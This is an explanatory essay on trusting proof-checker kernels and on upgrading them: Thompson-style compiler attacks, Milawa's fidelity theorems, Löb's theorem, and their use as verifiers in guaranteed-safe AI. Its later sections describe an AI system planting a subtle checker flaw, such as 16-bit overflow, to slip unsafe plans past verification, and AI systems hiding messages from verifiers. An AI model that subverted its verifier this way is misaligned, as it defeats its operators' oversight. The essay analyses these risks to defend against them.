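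Kernels written in different languages can still share part of their toolchain. Clang and the Rust compiler both use LLVM to generate machine code, so one change in LLVM could affect the official kernel, nanoda, kiota and con-ron. Compiling the official kernel with GCC instead would remove this overlap. Con-agua is an assembly-language program, so it needs no compiler, but it still needs an assembler, which Wheeler considers an excellent place to hide a change.

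StageX's Rust compiler is bootstrapped from the 181-byte seed, so someone could build nanoda with it, and build the official kernel with Zakaria's version of Clang. Both builds look fairly routine, and they would help most users more than ruling out hidden changes in Lean's own compiler, since neither nanoda nor the C++ part of the official kernel uses that compiler.

A sceptic can also write a new checker. Thompson's moral was that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself". Few people can follow that rule for a C compiler, but writing a proof checker of a few thousand lines is more realistic. Its author still has to compile it, but an attacker who altered the compiler years earlier could hardly have anticipated the checker's source.

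### Does CakeML escape?

Because HOL4 derives the CakeML compiler's machine code by inference, Thompson's original attack can't affect that code. But a corrupted Poly/ML could make HOL4 accept a false step in the derivation, or alter a few bytes as HOL4 writes the machine code to a file. CakeML therefore moves the trust to HOL4 and Poly/ML. The linker that produces the finished program could also alter the machine code, although anyone can compare the code in that program with the code in the theorem.

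The move is still worthwhile because the machine code is the value of a mathematical function. Any system that can evaluate the function can compute the code again, and every bit has to match. This is much like Wheeler's test, except that T can be another proof assistant, or HOL4 running on Moscow ML, though the computation would probably be very slow. A match would also show more than a match in Wheeler's test, which leaves open whether the compiler's source is correct, because CakeML's developers have proved that their compiler translates programs correctly.

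None of these comparisons would detect tampering that affects every processor involved. Thompson thought a well-placed bug in microcode, the lowest level of a processor's instructions, would be almost impossible to find. Wheeler notes that comparing two chips is fundamentally harder than comparing two files. StageX's maintainers reduce this risk by building each package on processors from different manufacturers, and anyone who recomputes CakeML's machine code could do the same.

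## Replacing a trusted checker with a new one

Lean's developers publish a new version about once a month, so a user with good reasons to trust one version of the kernel soon has to decide whether to trust the next. A faulty change to the kernel may make it reject valid proofs, which people notice quickly because their work stops compiling. It may also make the kernel accept false theorems, which is harder to notice because nothing visibly breaks.

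### How developers check a change to the kernel

Review is the usual first step. De Moura reports that Breitner reviewed the fix for bug #14576 and suggested improvements before it was merged. Carneiro hopes that lean4lean's proof will eventually help developers vet such changes. Reviewers mostly read the changed lines, but the same mistake may also be elsewhere in the code. When Lean's developers corrected the kernel's test for whether a type is a proposition, the code for inductive types contained a copy of the old test. According to Lean's release notes, the copy was fixed in a separate change.

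Developers also recheck whole libraries. The Lean community's *The Lean Github ecosystem* describes an automated system that tries to build all of Mathlib with each proposed change to Lean. If the build fails, the change gets the label `breaks-mathlib`. Lean's *Pull requests* explains that this label doesn't necessarily block the change, but that someone must have a plan for the repairs.

Running a new kernel on Mathlib is a good test for wrongly rejected proofs but a poor one for wrongly accepted proofs, because almost everything in Mathlib is true and a kernel that accepted every file unchecked would pass. The test is useful for assessing soundness mainly after a bug fix, when a failure could mean that a library proof had relied on the bug.

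Building a library from its proof scripts tests the new elaborator as well as the new kernel. In February 2026, Kim Morrison asked Lean's users for help with Mathlib proofs that a proposed change had broken and that Morrison had temporarily replaced with `sorry`. To test the kernel alone, developers can export the finished proofs and have the old and new kernels check the same file.

Running two kernels side by side like this reveals a mistake only if one of them doesn't make it and some file triggers it. Two bugs in Rocq's guard checker illustrate these limits. VulnCheck reports that the bug involving functions that call one another first appeared in version 8.20. Versions 8.19 and 8.20 would have disagreed about a definition that exploited it, but an ordinary library is unlikely to contain one. In the other bug, a recursive function passes itself as an argument to a second recursive function,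 which then calls it on a value that isn't smaller. Rocq found such a call when the second function was an ordinary definition, which it unfolded, but missed it when the second function was recursive. VulnCheck lists every version before 9.2.0 as affected, so an old kernel and a new one from that range would both have accepted the resulting proof of `False`.

Many projects pin the version of the proof assistant they use. In Lean, they name it in the `lean-toolchain` file. A project pinned to Rocq 8.19 would have avoided the bug that arrived in 8.20, but not the older one. Pinning also keeps a known bug in use until someone edits the file or the developers fix the old version too. Coq's *critical-bugs* records a bug that Georgi Guninski found in 2010. The developers fixed it in two branches within two days, but the fix took more than nine months to reach the 8.2 branch.

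After fixing a bug, developers usually keep the exploit as a test. Rocq's list gives the test file for many bugs, and Lean's developers added tests for the July exploit and for a related case that Adjedj raised. These tests stop the same exploit from working again but may not cover variants, such as the second of the OpenAI agent's two exploits for one September bug.

Some changes are safe because they only make the kernel stricter, so the old kernel would have accepted every proof that the new one accepts. For example, Lean 4.34.0 type-checks the recursors that the kernel generates, and by default it does not compute whole numbers larger than 128 MB. Most useful upgrades do more than this, so the user needs another reason to believe that the new checker does not accept invalid proofs.

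### Milawa's eleven levels

*A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover* (Davis, 2009) presents Milawa, a simplified version of ACL2, a proof assistant that engineers use to verify hardware and software. Milawa starts with a checker called Level 1, which accepts only the most basic steps of logic, and ends with Level 11, which accepts a whole run of automated proof search as a single step. Before its kernel moves up a level, Milawa requires a proof that every statement the new level accepts has a Level 1 proof.

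The levels exist because Level 1 proofs are impractically long. Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, took one moderately difficult lemma and had Milawa construct a proof of it at each level:

| Level | What it adds | Size of the proof (million ordered pairs) | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The basic rules | Ran past 25 GB of memory | – |
| 2 | Simple rules for "or" and "not" | 8,289 | 8.7 hours |
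| 3 | Equality and basic functions | 4,310 | 1.5 hours |
| 4 | Groundwork for later levels | 1,117 | 47 minutes |
| 5 | Reasoning from recorded assumptions | 1,049 | 52 minutes |
| 6 | The core of case splitting | 426 | 46 minutes |
| 7 | Full case splitting | 222 | 31 minutes |
| 8 | Recorded rewriting steps | 171 | 24 minutes |
| 9 | Rewriting with unconditional equations | 129 | 7 minutes |
| 10 | Rewriting with conditional equations | 58 | 8 minutes |
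| 11 | All the remaining tactics | 27 | 3 minutes |

#### From Level 1 to Level 2

Level 2 adds 26 rules. One of them derives B ∨ A from A ∨ B, where ∨ means "or". Level 1 has no such rule, but it has these two:

$$\neg A \lor A \qquad\qquad \frac{A \lor B \qquad \neg A \lor C}{B \lor C}$$

The left-hand rule allows a proof to state ¬A ∨ A at any point. The right-hand rule is called cut. Together they can swap the two halves of A ∨ B:

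1. A ∨ B is given.
2. ¬A ∨ A holds by the left-hand rule.
3. Cut, with A in place of C, gives B ∨ A.

The Level 2 checker accepts the swap as one step. It checks only that the conclusion has the same two halves as the earlier statement, in reverse order.

To justify this, Davis wrote a function that takes a proof of A ∨ B and adds the Level 1 steps above. He proved that the result is a well-formed proof, that its conclusion is B ∨ A, and that Level 1 accepts it if Level 1 accepts the proof of A ∨ B. There is a similar function for each of the other new rules.

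An induction then shows that every Level 2 proof has a Level 1 counterpart. Suppose that each smaller proof inside a Level 2 proof has one. If the last step uses an old rule, Level 1 accepts that step as it is. If it uses a new rule, the function for that rule supplies the missing steps.

Write $L_1(p)$ when Level 1 accepts the proof $p$, $L_2(x)$ when Level 2 accepts $x$, and $c(x)$ for the conclusion of $x$. The fidelity theorem is then

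$$\forall x\,\Big(L_2(x) \to \exists p\,\big(L_1(p) \wedge c(p) = c(x)\big)\Big).$$

The formula leaves out the current lists of axioms, theorems and functions, which both checkers also take as input. Milawa's logic has no symbol for "there exists", so Davis used a function defined to pick out a suitable $p$ whenever there is one. No program can compute this function in general, and Milawa stops with an error if anyone tries to run it.

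Davis had to prove this theorem in Level 1 itself and had worried that the proof would be too long to produce. The finished proof had 4,188 lemmas and theorems and took up 1.7 GB. About four fifths of this was general material, such as facts about lists, that later levels could reuse. With Level 2 installed, the proof for Level 3 could be shorter, and so on up to Level 11. The complete set has 13,563 theorems, and in 2009 Davis's three test computers took between 14 and 31 hours to check it.

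Davis found these proofs with the automated prover that became Level 11, before he had grounds to trust it. That was safe because a lower level checked each proof. Davis calls Milawa "self verifying" for this reason.

The fidelity theorem doesn't guarantee that a new checker is useful, since a checker that rejected every proof would satisfy it. Davis had each level accept all the steps of the levels below, so that every proof accepted at one level would also be accepted at the next.

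### Why believe what the new checker accepts?

A user changes Milawa's checker by giving the command `switch` with the name of a new one. The kernel looks for that checker's fidelity theorem among the theorems it has already accepted. If the theorem is there, the kernel uses the new checker from then on.

Let $T$ be the old logic, and write $\Box\varphi$ for "$\varphi$ has a Level 1 proof". Suppose the new checker accepts a proof $x$ of a statement $\varphi$. The argument for believing $\varphi$ goes like this:

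1. The old checker accepted the fidelity theorem, so $T$ proves it.
2. The new checker accepted $x$. This is a finite calculation that $T$ can repeat, so $T$ proves $\Box\varphi$.
3. There really is a Level 1 proof of $\varphi$.
4. Therefore $\varphi$ is true.

Line 1 assumes that the old checker implements $T$ correctly. Line 2 assumes that the program that ran is the function that the fidelity theorem describes. To meet this assumption, Milawa gives every new definition to the Lisp system as well as to the logic, and prevents users from redefining the kernel's own functions. Line 4 assumes only that what $T$ proves is true, which users of the old system already believed.

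Line 3 needs more than the consistency of $T$. Let $U$ be $T$ plus the axiom "$T$ is inconsistent". As in the earlier example with ZFC, $U$ is consistent if $T$ is. But $U$ proves that $T$ contains a contradiction, and therefore that $U$ does too, since $U$ includes $T$. Everything follows from a contradiction, so $U$ proves that every statement has a proof in $U$. It therefore proves the fidelity theorem for every possible checker, including one that accepts 1 = 0. Someone who ran Milawa's procedure with $U$ as the old logic could install that checker, even though $U$ is consistent.

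Line 3 requires $T$ to be $\Sigma_1$-sound, meaning that whenever $T$ proves that something with a mechanically checkable property exists, it does exist. This is a modest assumption, and anyone who believes what $T$ proves about whole numbers has already made it.

Consistency is enough if the fidelity theorem names a function that constructs the Level 1 proof:

$$\forall x\,\Big(L_2(x) \to L_1(\text{build}(x)) \wedge c(\text{build}(x)) = c(x)\Big).$$

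If build(x) always finishes, a finite computation can check each case, and a consistent logic can't prove a false statement of this kind. Davis's method supplies such functions, although the `switch` command requires only the weaker theorem. With enough computer memory, a sceptic could run the function on one important proof and give the result to Level 1.

#### Who makes the switch

Milawa doesn't conflict with Gödel's or Löb's theorem because the step from $\Box\varphi$ to $\varphi$ happens outside the logic. $T$ never proves "if $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$", which by Löb's theorem it could do only for statements it proves anyway. Instead, $T$ proves $\Box\varphi$, a statement about proofs, and the kernel's command loop, which is ordinary Lisp code, then adds $\varphi$ itself to the list of theorems. Milawa's developers decided that a proved fidelity theorem is a good enough reason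 to change checkers. If $T$ is $\Sigma_1$-sound, they were right, and the switch adds no new theorems, because every $\varphi$ accepted this way already has a Level 1 proof.

A fidelity theorem can't fix a soundness bug in the old checker, because a Level 2 with the same bug as Level 1 satisfies the theorem. An attacker who found such a bug could also use it just once, to prove a false fidelity theorem for a corrupt checker, and then install that checker. Fixing Level 1 afterwards wouldn't remove the corrupt checker, so after any fix to Level 1, someone would have to rerun the whole chain of fidelity proofs from the bottom.

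### A proof that the switch is safe

All of Milawa's levels depend on its logic, its 1,700-line kernel and the Lisp system that runs it. By 2015, Davis and Magnus Myreen had verified all three using HOL4. Ordinary Lisp systems are far too large to verify this way, so they wrote their own, called Jitawa, which has about 8,200 machine instructions. It includes a compiler because Milawa receives new checkers while it is running, and they have to be fast. An earlier verified Lisp, which interpreted programs directly, was much too slow and couldn't handle enough memory.

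Davis and Myreen first proved that Milawa's rules derive only true statements. They then proved that, whatever commands a user gives, the current checker accepts only statements that the rules can derive. This holds at the start, when the checker is Level 1. At each switch to a new checker, Milawa has already proved a fidelity theorem, which must be true because the rules derive only true statements. The new checker therefore accepts nothing that Level 1 couldn't prove.

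HOL4 thus proved the assumptions behind lines 3 and 4, which Milawa could not have done for itself. HOL4's logic is strong enough to do this without the kind of extra axiom Harrison needed to prove the consistency of HOL in HOL.

The final theorem, proved about the machine code, is that Milawa running on Jitawa either stops with an error message or prints only true theorems, whatever the input. This covers any checker a user manages to install, not just Davis's eleven. A Lisp system that always stopped with an error would also satisfy the theorem, so Davis and Myreen showed that Jitawa works by running every step up to Level 11 on it. This took five days, about eight times as long as on a standard Lisp system.

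The proof also turned up two small faults in the kernel. One was an omission from its initial table of functions, and the other let it accept definitions with malformed parameter lists. Davis and Myreen could see no way to derive a false statement from either. But both faults were printed in Davis's dissertation, and many careful readers had missed them, even though the kernel was meant to be obviously correct. This suggests that review is weak as the main safeguard when a kernel changes.

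Building and verifying Milawa and Jitawa took about four person-years. As with Candle, users still have to trust HOL4, the operating system and the model of the processor.

### Three kinds of upgrade

How much the old system can do to justify its replacement depends on what the replacement adds.

#### A faster checker for the same theorems

Lean Kernel Arena's *sonanoda* describes a version of nanoda with a shortcut. Suppose a function f takes a number, a proof and another number, and the checker has to decide whether `f a h b` equals `f a' h' b'`. Lean treats all proofs of the same proposition as equal, so nanoda compares the propositions that h and h' prove. Sonanoda skips this comparison because h and h' must prove the same proposition if a equals a' and both expressions are well typed.

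Sonanoda rejected all 49 invalid proofs then in the arena and accepted 100 of the 102 valid ones. It checked the large development cedar in 1.4 minutes, 41% less time. The tests can't show that both expressions are well typed every time the checker uses the shortcut. A fidelity proof would have to establish this, and the unchecked expression behind bug #14576 shows that the condition can fail.

A fidelity proof might also have caught the September bug, which involved Lean's kernel grouping expressions it had found equal. The proof would have had to show that this kernel rejects everything that a kernel without this grouping rejects, and any attempt to show that would have failed.

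When the new checker uses the same logic as the old one, the old system can in principle do all the verification needed to justify the replacement. Because the logic is unchanged, a user who accepted the old theorems doesn't have to accept any new mathematics.

#### New rules that prove nothing new

A logic $T'$ is a conservative extension of $T$ if it includes $T$ and proves no statement in $T$'s language that $T$ doesn't already prove. Milawa's levels are a simple case, because their new rules only abbreviate Level 1 steps. Adding a definition also gives a conservative extension. If a user defines $c$ as 2 + 2, anyone can turn a proof that mentions $c$ into one that doesn't by replacing $c$ with 2 + 2. Since $c$ isn't in the old checker's language, the fidelity theorem has to be changed slightly so that it is about the translated statement.

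Recursive definitions are riskier, and to keep out ones like $f(n) = f(n) + 1$, Milawa requires a proof that each recursive function terminates. But this rule also excludes harmless definitions such as

$$g(n) = g(n+1).$$

A program for $g$ would run forever, but many functions satisfy the equation, such as the one that is always 0. Some function also satisfies the equation for any tail-recursive definition. A tail-recursive function returns the result of its recursive call unchanged, so where the calls never end, every number in the chain can have the same value.

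Davis and Myreen proved in HOL4 that Milawa could safely accept tail-recursive definitions without a termination proof. They left the new rule out because the kernel itself might then run forever, which would have complicated their final theorem. Their proof was done in a stronger system and is not a fidelity theorem inside Milawa, so a user who relied on it would be trusting HOL4 for the upgrade.

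#### A stronger logic

Let $\mathrm{Con}(T)$ be the statement that $T$ is consistent, and let $T'$ be $T$ with $\mathrm{Con}(T)$ as a new axiom. If $T$ is consistent, $T'$ proves something that $T$ doesn't, namely $\mathrm{Con}(T)$. The fidelity theorem for $T'$ is therefore false. $T$ might still prove it, but only at a high price:

1. $\mathrm{Con}(T)$ is an axiom of $T'$, and $T$ can prove this.
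2. By the fidelity theorem, $T$ proves that $T$ proves $\mathrm{Con}(T)$.
3. $T$ can also prove Gödel's second theorem, by which a system that proves its own consistency is inconsistent.
4. So $T$ proves that $T$ is inconsistent.

Either this is true, or $T$ has proved something false. In both cases its approval of $T'$ is worthless.

$T$ can't give a weaker assurance either. Suppose $T$ proved "if $T$ is consistent, then $T'$ is consistent". $T'$ has the consistency of $T$ as an axiom, so $T'$ would prove its own consistency and would therefore be inconsistent. $T'$ is $T$ plus that axiom, so $T$ would refute the axiom, which again means proving its own inconsistency.

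Someone who believes that everything $T$ proves is true has an excellent reason to accept $T'$, because true statements can't contradict one another. But this reason depends on a belief about $T$, and the old checker has no proof of that belief to check. A kernel that worked like Milawa's would therefore reject the switch, and a person would have to install $T'$ by hand.

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) gave HOL4 a method for getting from "HOL proves $\varphi$" to $\varphi$ itself, but the method depends on an extra assumption about a large cardinal. HOL doesn't justify this assumption, so users have to accept it on other grounds.

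Some stronger logics require less additional trust. Gödel proved that adding the axiom of choice to ZF, set theory without that axiom, can't introduce a contradiction unless ZF already contains one, and ZF itself can carry out the proof. There is no fidelity theorem, because choice allows theorems that ZF can't prove, and users have to decide for themselves whether to believe them. But if ZF is consistent, the new logic can't prove a false statement that every number has some property, provided a finite computation can check the property for any given number.

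## Replacing the verifier in guaranteed-safe AI

If a faulty checker lets a false theorem into a library, people can withdraw it once they notice. Some researchers want proof checkers to decide what AI systems may do in the physical world, where a wrong decision could be impossible to undo. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, defined this family of proposals by its three parts:

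- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier provides a guarantee, such as a proof certificate, that the AI system meets the specification relative to the world model.

Suppose an AI system runs the pumps that fill a town's water tank. The world model is that each hour the level rises by whatever the pumps add and falls by the town's demand, which is between 200 and 400 mm. The specification is that the level stays between 1,000 and 9,000 mm for the next 24 hours. The AI system proposes how much to pump each hour, and as a certificate it supplies a table with a lower bound $a_t$ and an upper bound $b_t$ on the level after $t$ hours. If the plan adds $u_t$ in the next hour, a checker only has to make sure that

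$$a_{t+1} \le a_t + u_t - 400, \qquad b_{t+1} \ge b_t + u_t - 200, \qquad 1000 \le a_t, \qquad b_t \le 9000,$$

and that the measured level lies between $a_0$ and $b_0$. If the level starts between 5,000 and 5,100 mm and the pumps add 300 mm an hour, it will be between 2,600 and 7,500 mm a day later, so the plan passes. The AI system may have found the plan by any method at all, and nobody has to understand how.

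Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from Level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to Level 10. Levels 1 to 5 are forms of testing, from ad hoc trials to automated searches that use the system's internal states. At Levels 6 and 7, the search would cover every possible input if it ran forever, and Level 8 adds a bound on how much is left to cover after a finite time. Level 9 gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which can be zero. Level 10 also requires a proof short enough for people to read.

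According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, only verifiers at Levels 8 to 10 are strong enough. It treats Level 9 as sufficient for formal proofs, because people can read the program that checks the proof, which is only a few hundred lines long, instead of the proof itself. This applies the de Bruijn criterion to safety, so the safety guarantee depends on those few hundred lines being correct.

### Safeguarded AI in 2026

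The best-known attempt to build such systems is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. Its first director, David Dalrymple, wanted to show that AI could manage things like power grids under mathematical guarantees. He hoped this would persuade people that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its proposals.

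AI then improved faster than he had expected. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that the programme had dropped its plan to pay a team to train specialised AI systems because ordinary frontier models would probably soon be able to do much of the work. The programme redirected the money to its toolkit for modelling and verification. According to ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, it has also dropped a planned funding call for physical applications and now focuses on cybersecurity. ARIA is backing eight new projects with £22 million to find out whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware.

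Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the new aims in May 2026. She writes in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme will try to make society more resilient, starting with verified software. The programme is due to end in late 2027. The AI-written proofs about the machine code of Signal's library are similar work outside the programme.

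None of these plans includes a procedure for replacing the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest letting an AI system run for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. This allows the AI system to be replaced, but the verifier stays the same. Dalrymple's remark in the interview that AI systems should be able to extend the toolkit comes closest to addressing changes to the verifier.

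There will be pressure to replace the verifier. Ammann wants many AI agents to check proofs in parallel, without waiting for a single kernel, and perhaps on the same machines as the models that write the proofs. Existing kernels were not designed for this, and AI systems are the obvious candidates to write new ones.

### A faster checker for the same certificates

Suppose the water company's checker is a general proof kernel that justifies every addition and comparison in the table by rules of logic. The AI system proposes a replacement that does the arithmetic directly and runs about a thousand times faster. To save time, the new checker uses 16-bit numbers, which run from 0 to 65,535 and then start again at 0.

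The town has two pumps. If a plan has each pump add 32,768 mm in one hour, the total is 65,536 mm, but the new checker computes it as 0, so it predicts that the level will fall slightly. The real pumps would run at full speed until the tank overflowed. No sensible plan includes such numbers, but someone looking for a way past the checker would try them early.

The practices that proof-assistant developers use would each help with a different part of this upgrade.

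The new checker is perhaps fifty lines long, so an engineer can read all of it and may well notice the 16-bit numbers. But careful readers missed two faults in Milawa's published kernel, and reading gets less reliable with repetition. If the AI system proposes an improvement every week, the engineers will either delay the upgrades or start to skim the code.

Running several checkers side by side on last year's plans would reveal nothing, because the old and new checkers agree on every plan with ordinary numbers. The old checker is more useful for the final decision. The AI system can test thousands of plans with the new, faster checker while it searches, and the old checker then checks the one plan the company intends to carry out. The company gets most of the speed without having to trust the new checker. This works unless the final check has to be fast too, as it might for a power grid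 that must respond within milliseconds.

A *proof about the machine code* would guarantee that the running program computes the same function as its source. If the source uses 16-bit arithmetic, the machine code will too. Such a proof is still useful, and with a verified compiler like CakeML's it would add little work to each upgrade.

A *clean build* lets the company, its regulator and an outside expert each compile the source and check that the result matches the file installed at the pumping station. This is especially important if the AI system had access to the machine that built the checker. Ammann notes that anyone who relies on someone else's proof needs good reason to believe that the proof is about the system in question. Matching builds provide that reason for the software, although they can't reveal a mistake in the source.

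A *fidelity theorem* is the only one of the five certain to expose the fault, provided the old kernel is sound. It would state that whenever the new checker accepts a table, the old kernel's rules can prove that the plan is safe. To prove the theorem, the AI system would have to infer "the sum is at most 9,000" from "the 16-bit sum is at most 9,000", and that inference is invalid. The system could repair the program by making it first reject any plan in which a pump adds more than 10,000 mm in an hour. No sum could then reach 65,536, and the system could complete the proof.

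The company has to check this theorem only once per upgrade, so it can guard against bugs in the old kernel with methods that would be far too slow for daily plans. An engineer could write the theorem's statement in a trusted challenge file, and several unrelated kernels could take all night to check the proof.

### When the upgrade changes more than the speed

Now suppose the AI system proposes using a stronger logic $T'$, which is the old logic $T$ plus the axiom that $T$ is consistent. The reason it gives is that some safety proofs are much shorter in $T'$, which is quite possible.

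The ordinary fidelity theorem fails for such a logic, so the company might ask for less, namely a theorem that covers only claims about the tank:

1. If $T'$ were inconsistent, it would prove that every plan is safe, including one that floods the town.
2. By the limited fidelity theorem, $T$ would prove that this plan is safe as well.
3. $T$ can also work out by simple arithmetic that the plan is unsafe, so $T$ would be inconsistent.
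4. The limited theorem therefore implies that if $T$ is consistent, so is $T'$.

$T$ can't prove this unless $T'$ is inconsistent. So the old checker can't approve the new logic, even for water tanks, and people have to decide whether to accept the axiom, though in practice they should rarely need to.

The logics of Lean and Rocq are already far stronger than a water company is likely to need, so the company can choose a strong logic at the start and keep it.

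A new kind of certificate is a more likely request. In place of a table, the AI system might supply a function $V$ that gives each water level a danger score:

- $V$ is never negative, and it is at least 1 at every unsafe level.
- From any safe level, the average score an hour later is no higher than the score now.

If the tank starts at level $h$, the probability that it ever becomes unsafe is then at most $V(h)$, so a score of 0.001 means a risk of at most one in a thousand. This is because, if we stop the clock when the level first becomes unsafe, the average score still can't have risen above $V(h)$, and every run that became unsafe has a score of at least 1.

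The old logic can prove this argument correct, so the old kernel can verify a checker for these certificates. But the conclusion has changed from "the level stays safe" to "the level probably stays safe", and the world model now needs probabilities for the town's demand rather than just a range. No theorem about the checker can justify either change. The company would be adopting a new specification and a new world model while calling it a software upgrade.

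$V$ may also be a neural network. Ammann expects such learned certificates to be useful for systems too complicated for ordinary proofs, with AI doing the hard search and a small trusted program checking the result. That program has to establish the two conditions for every possible level. Proofs usually treat a network's weights and outputs as exact real numbers, but computers round them. In common 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, so adding 1 twice changes nothing, while adding 2 once gives the right answer. A network can therefore produce slightly different outputs on hardware that adds the same numbers in a different order. If the average score falls by a tiny amount each hour, rounding can turn the fall into a rise. A sound checker has to bound these errors for the program that actually runs.

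Some verifiers also make random errors because they rely on sampling. Suppose one wrongly approves a bad plan once in a thousand attempts. This may be acceptable for a single plan from an honest author, but an author who can submit a thousand bad plans has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved, if the errors are independent. A proof kernel gives the same answer every time, so resubmitting the same bad proof doesn't make it more likely to be accepted.

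### An author that looks for mistakes

In the water company's case, the same AI system writes the plan, the certificate and the new checker. It could leave a subtle flaw in the checker and exploit it months later.

A trusted kernel is much harder to cheat than a set of test cases because a proof has to cover every case, as Dalrymple said in his interview. But AI-assisted searches broke several kernels in 2026, and a system that trains against a kernel has every opportunity to find such bugs. Putting the checker close to the model, as Ammann suggests for speed, would make attacks easier unless the two remain well isolated.

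False safety certificates would also be harder to spot than false theorems. Kumar's disproof of the Collatz conjecture was suspicious because of what it claimed to prove, but a false certificate for the water tank has the same conclusion as a true one, that today's plan is safe. Experts also won't have 48 hours to examine the certificate, as they do in the bet about flawed Lean proofs, because the pumps will have carried out the plan by then.

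Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) proposes a defence against AI systems that hide messages or tricks in their answers. The verifier would require a proof that the answer is the *only* correct one, so the AI system could only give that answer or decline. This could work for some planning problems, but it can't work for a new checker, because there are endless ways to write a program that does the same job. The freedom this gives an AI system writing the checker is a good reason to insist on a fidelity theorem even when the program looks harmless.

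### The Löbian obstacle

Researchers had studied AI systems that replace themselves long before ARIA's programme. An AI system that designs a more capable successor can't predict exactly what the successor will do, or it would not need the successor. It has to trust the successor on general grounds. This problem is called Vingean reflection, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, modelled this with agents that approve the construction of very similar agents. Suppose agent A takes an action only if the logic $T$ proves that the action is safe. A wants to build agent B, which will follow the same rule. Before it can do so, A has to prove that whatever B does will be safe:

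1. A can prove that B takes an action $b$ only if $T$ proves that $b$ is safe, which is written $\Box\,\text{safe}(b)$.
2. A needs to conclude that $b$ really is safe, so it needs $\Box\,\text{safe}(b) \to \text{safe}(b)$.
3. By Löb's theorem, $T$ proves this only if it already proves $\text{safe}(b)$.

A would therefore have to prove in advance that every action B could take is safe. A acts on its own proofs, but it can't justify building a copy of itself that does the same, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle.

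A could instead build a successor with a weaker logic that $T$ can prove sound. That successor would need a still weaker logic for its own successor, and so on. If each logic consists of the one below it plus a statement that the lower one is sound, an agent that starts ten steps above the bottom logic can have only ten generations of successors.

#### Fallenstein and Kumar's approach

In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar tried to get around the obstacle in a real proof assistant, HOL4. They distinguish the outer logic, in which a user proves theorems, from an inner copy of the same logic that the user reasons about. Under a large-cardinal assumption, the outer logic contains a collection of sets big enough to be a model of the inner one. Whatever the inner logic proves is true in this model. For a given statement $\varphi$, their program constructs a proof that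 $\varphi$ means the same inside the model as outside, so if the inner logic proves $\varphi$, the user can conclude $\varphi$ in the outer logic.

This works only once, because the large cardinal justifies trust in the inner logic from the outer logic but isn't available in the inner logic to justify trust in another copy. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore added *model polymorphism*, which assumes an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals without fixing how many a particular argument uses.

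A simplified version shows how this helps. Let $U(n)$ mean that there are at least $n$ suitable cardinals, and let $S(b,n)$ mean that nothing unsafe happens for $n$ steps after action $b$. Each agent takes an action $b$ only if HOL proves

$$\text{for all } n,\quad U(n) \to S(b,n).$$

Suppose A wants to build B, which follows the same rule, and building B does no immediate harm.

1. A assumes $U(n+1)$ and has to show that nothing unsafe happens for $n+1$ steps.
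2. The largest of the $n+1$ cardinals provides a model of HOL that contains the other $n$, so $U(n)$ is true in the model.
3. B takes an action $b$ only if HOL proves the formula above, so the formula is also true in the model.
4. $S(b,n)$ is therefore true in the model. It is about finitely many steps of a machine, so it is true outside the model too.
5. Building B adds one harmless step, which makes $n+1$.

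B can use the same argument to build C, and B's logic is no weaker than A's. The number of cardinals needed goes down by one at each step, but every agent proves its result for all $n$, so no agent runs out of cardinals. People still have to believe that $U(n)$ is true for every $n$, which is close to the assumption behind the set-theoretic models of Lean.

The result was some way from a working system. A reviewer for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy pointed out that Fallenstein and Kumar had formalised what counts as a proof but did not seem to have a program inside HOL that could check one. A self-replacing system would need such a program. Candle's verified kernel could now supply much of what was missing, though nobody appears to have combined it with their formalisation.

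### Does a fixed checker avoid the obstacle?

A reader of the blog post *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* suggested a simpler rule. Every agent would act only on proofs of safety in one fixed logic, and would build only agents that follow the same rule. The reader also asked whether never being able to improve their logic would be too great a drawback for the agents.

Guaranteed-safe AI resembles this proposal, except that the checker is outside the AI system. The water company can replace its AI system every month without proving anything about the new one, because the checker will examine each plan the new system makes. The company believes what the checker's logic proves, and the obstacle doesn't arise because this belief doesn't have to be a theorem.

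Each certificate also covers only a limited period. Monday's certificate covers Monday's pumping, not the plans that the checker will accept on Tuesday, so Monday's plan could leave the tank at a level from which no safe plan exists. Ammann's reply to the critics describes a way to prevent this. A simple backup controller takes over when necessary, and the verifier only has to show that the AI system never takes the tank beyond the point where the backup can recover it. This requires a proof about one fixed, simple program, but no trust in future proofs.

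The obstacle returns if the company wants a single certificate that the arrangement will stay safe for ten years, including every plan and checker that anyone approves in that time. Such a certificate would have to state that whatever the checker accepts in the future is true, which is the step Löb's theorem blocks. The obstacle also returns with the stronger logic, which the old checker can't approve.

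It doesn't return just because the new checker is faster, since the switch happens outside the logic, as in Milawa. The most workable arrangement therefore seems to be a fixed logic and replaceable checkers, with people deciding any changes to the logic. The main drawback is that an AI system can't adopt new axioms on its own, which hardly matters for pumps and firewalls but might matter for a system doing open-ended research.

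Agents that reason with probabilities may offer another way around the obstacle. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that it doesn't apply to such agents, and sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility would preserve their own properties. But an agent can be very confident in its successor without giving anyone else a certificate to check.

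### How much of the risk is in the checker?

This effort would be misplaced if checkers were a minor source of danger. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, whereas the worst threats from AI involve the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but by one analysis software accounts for only about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

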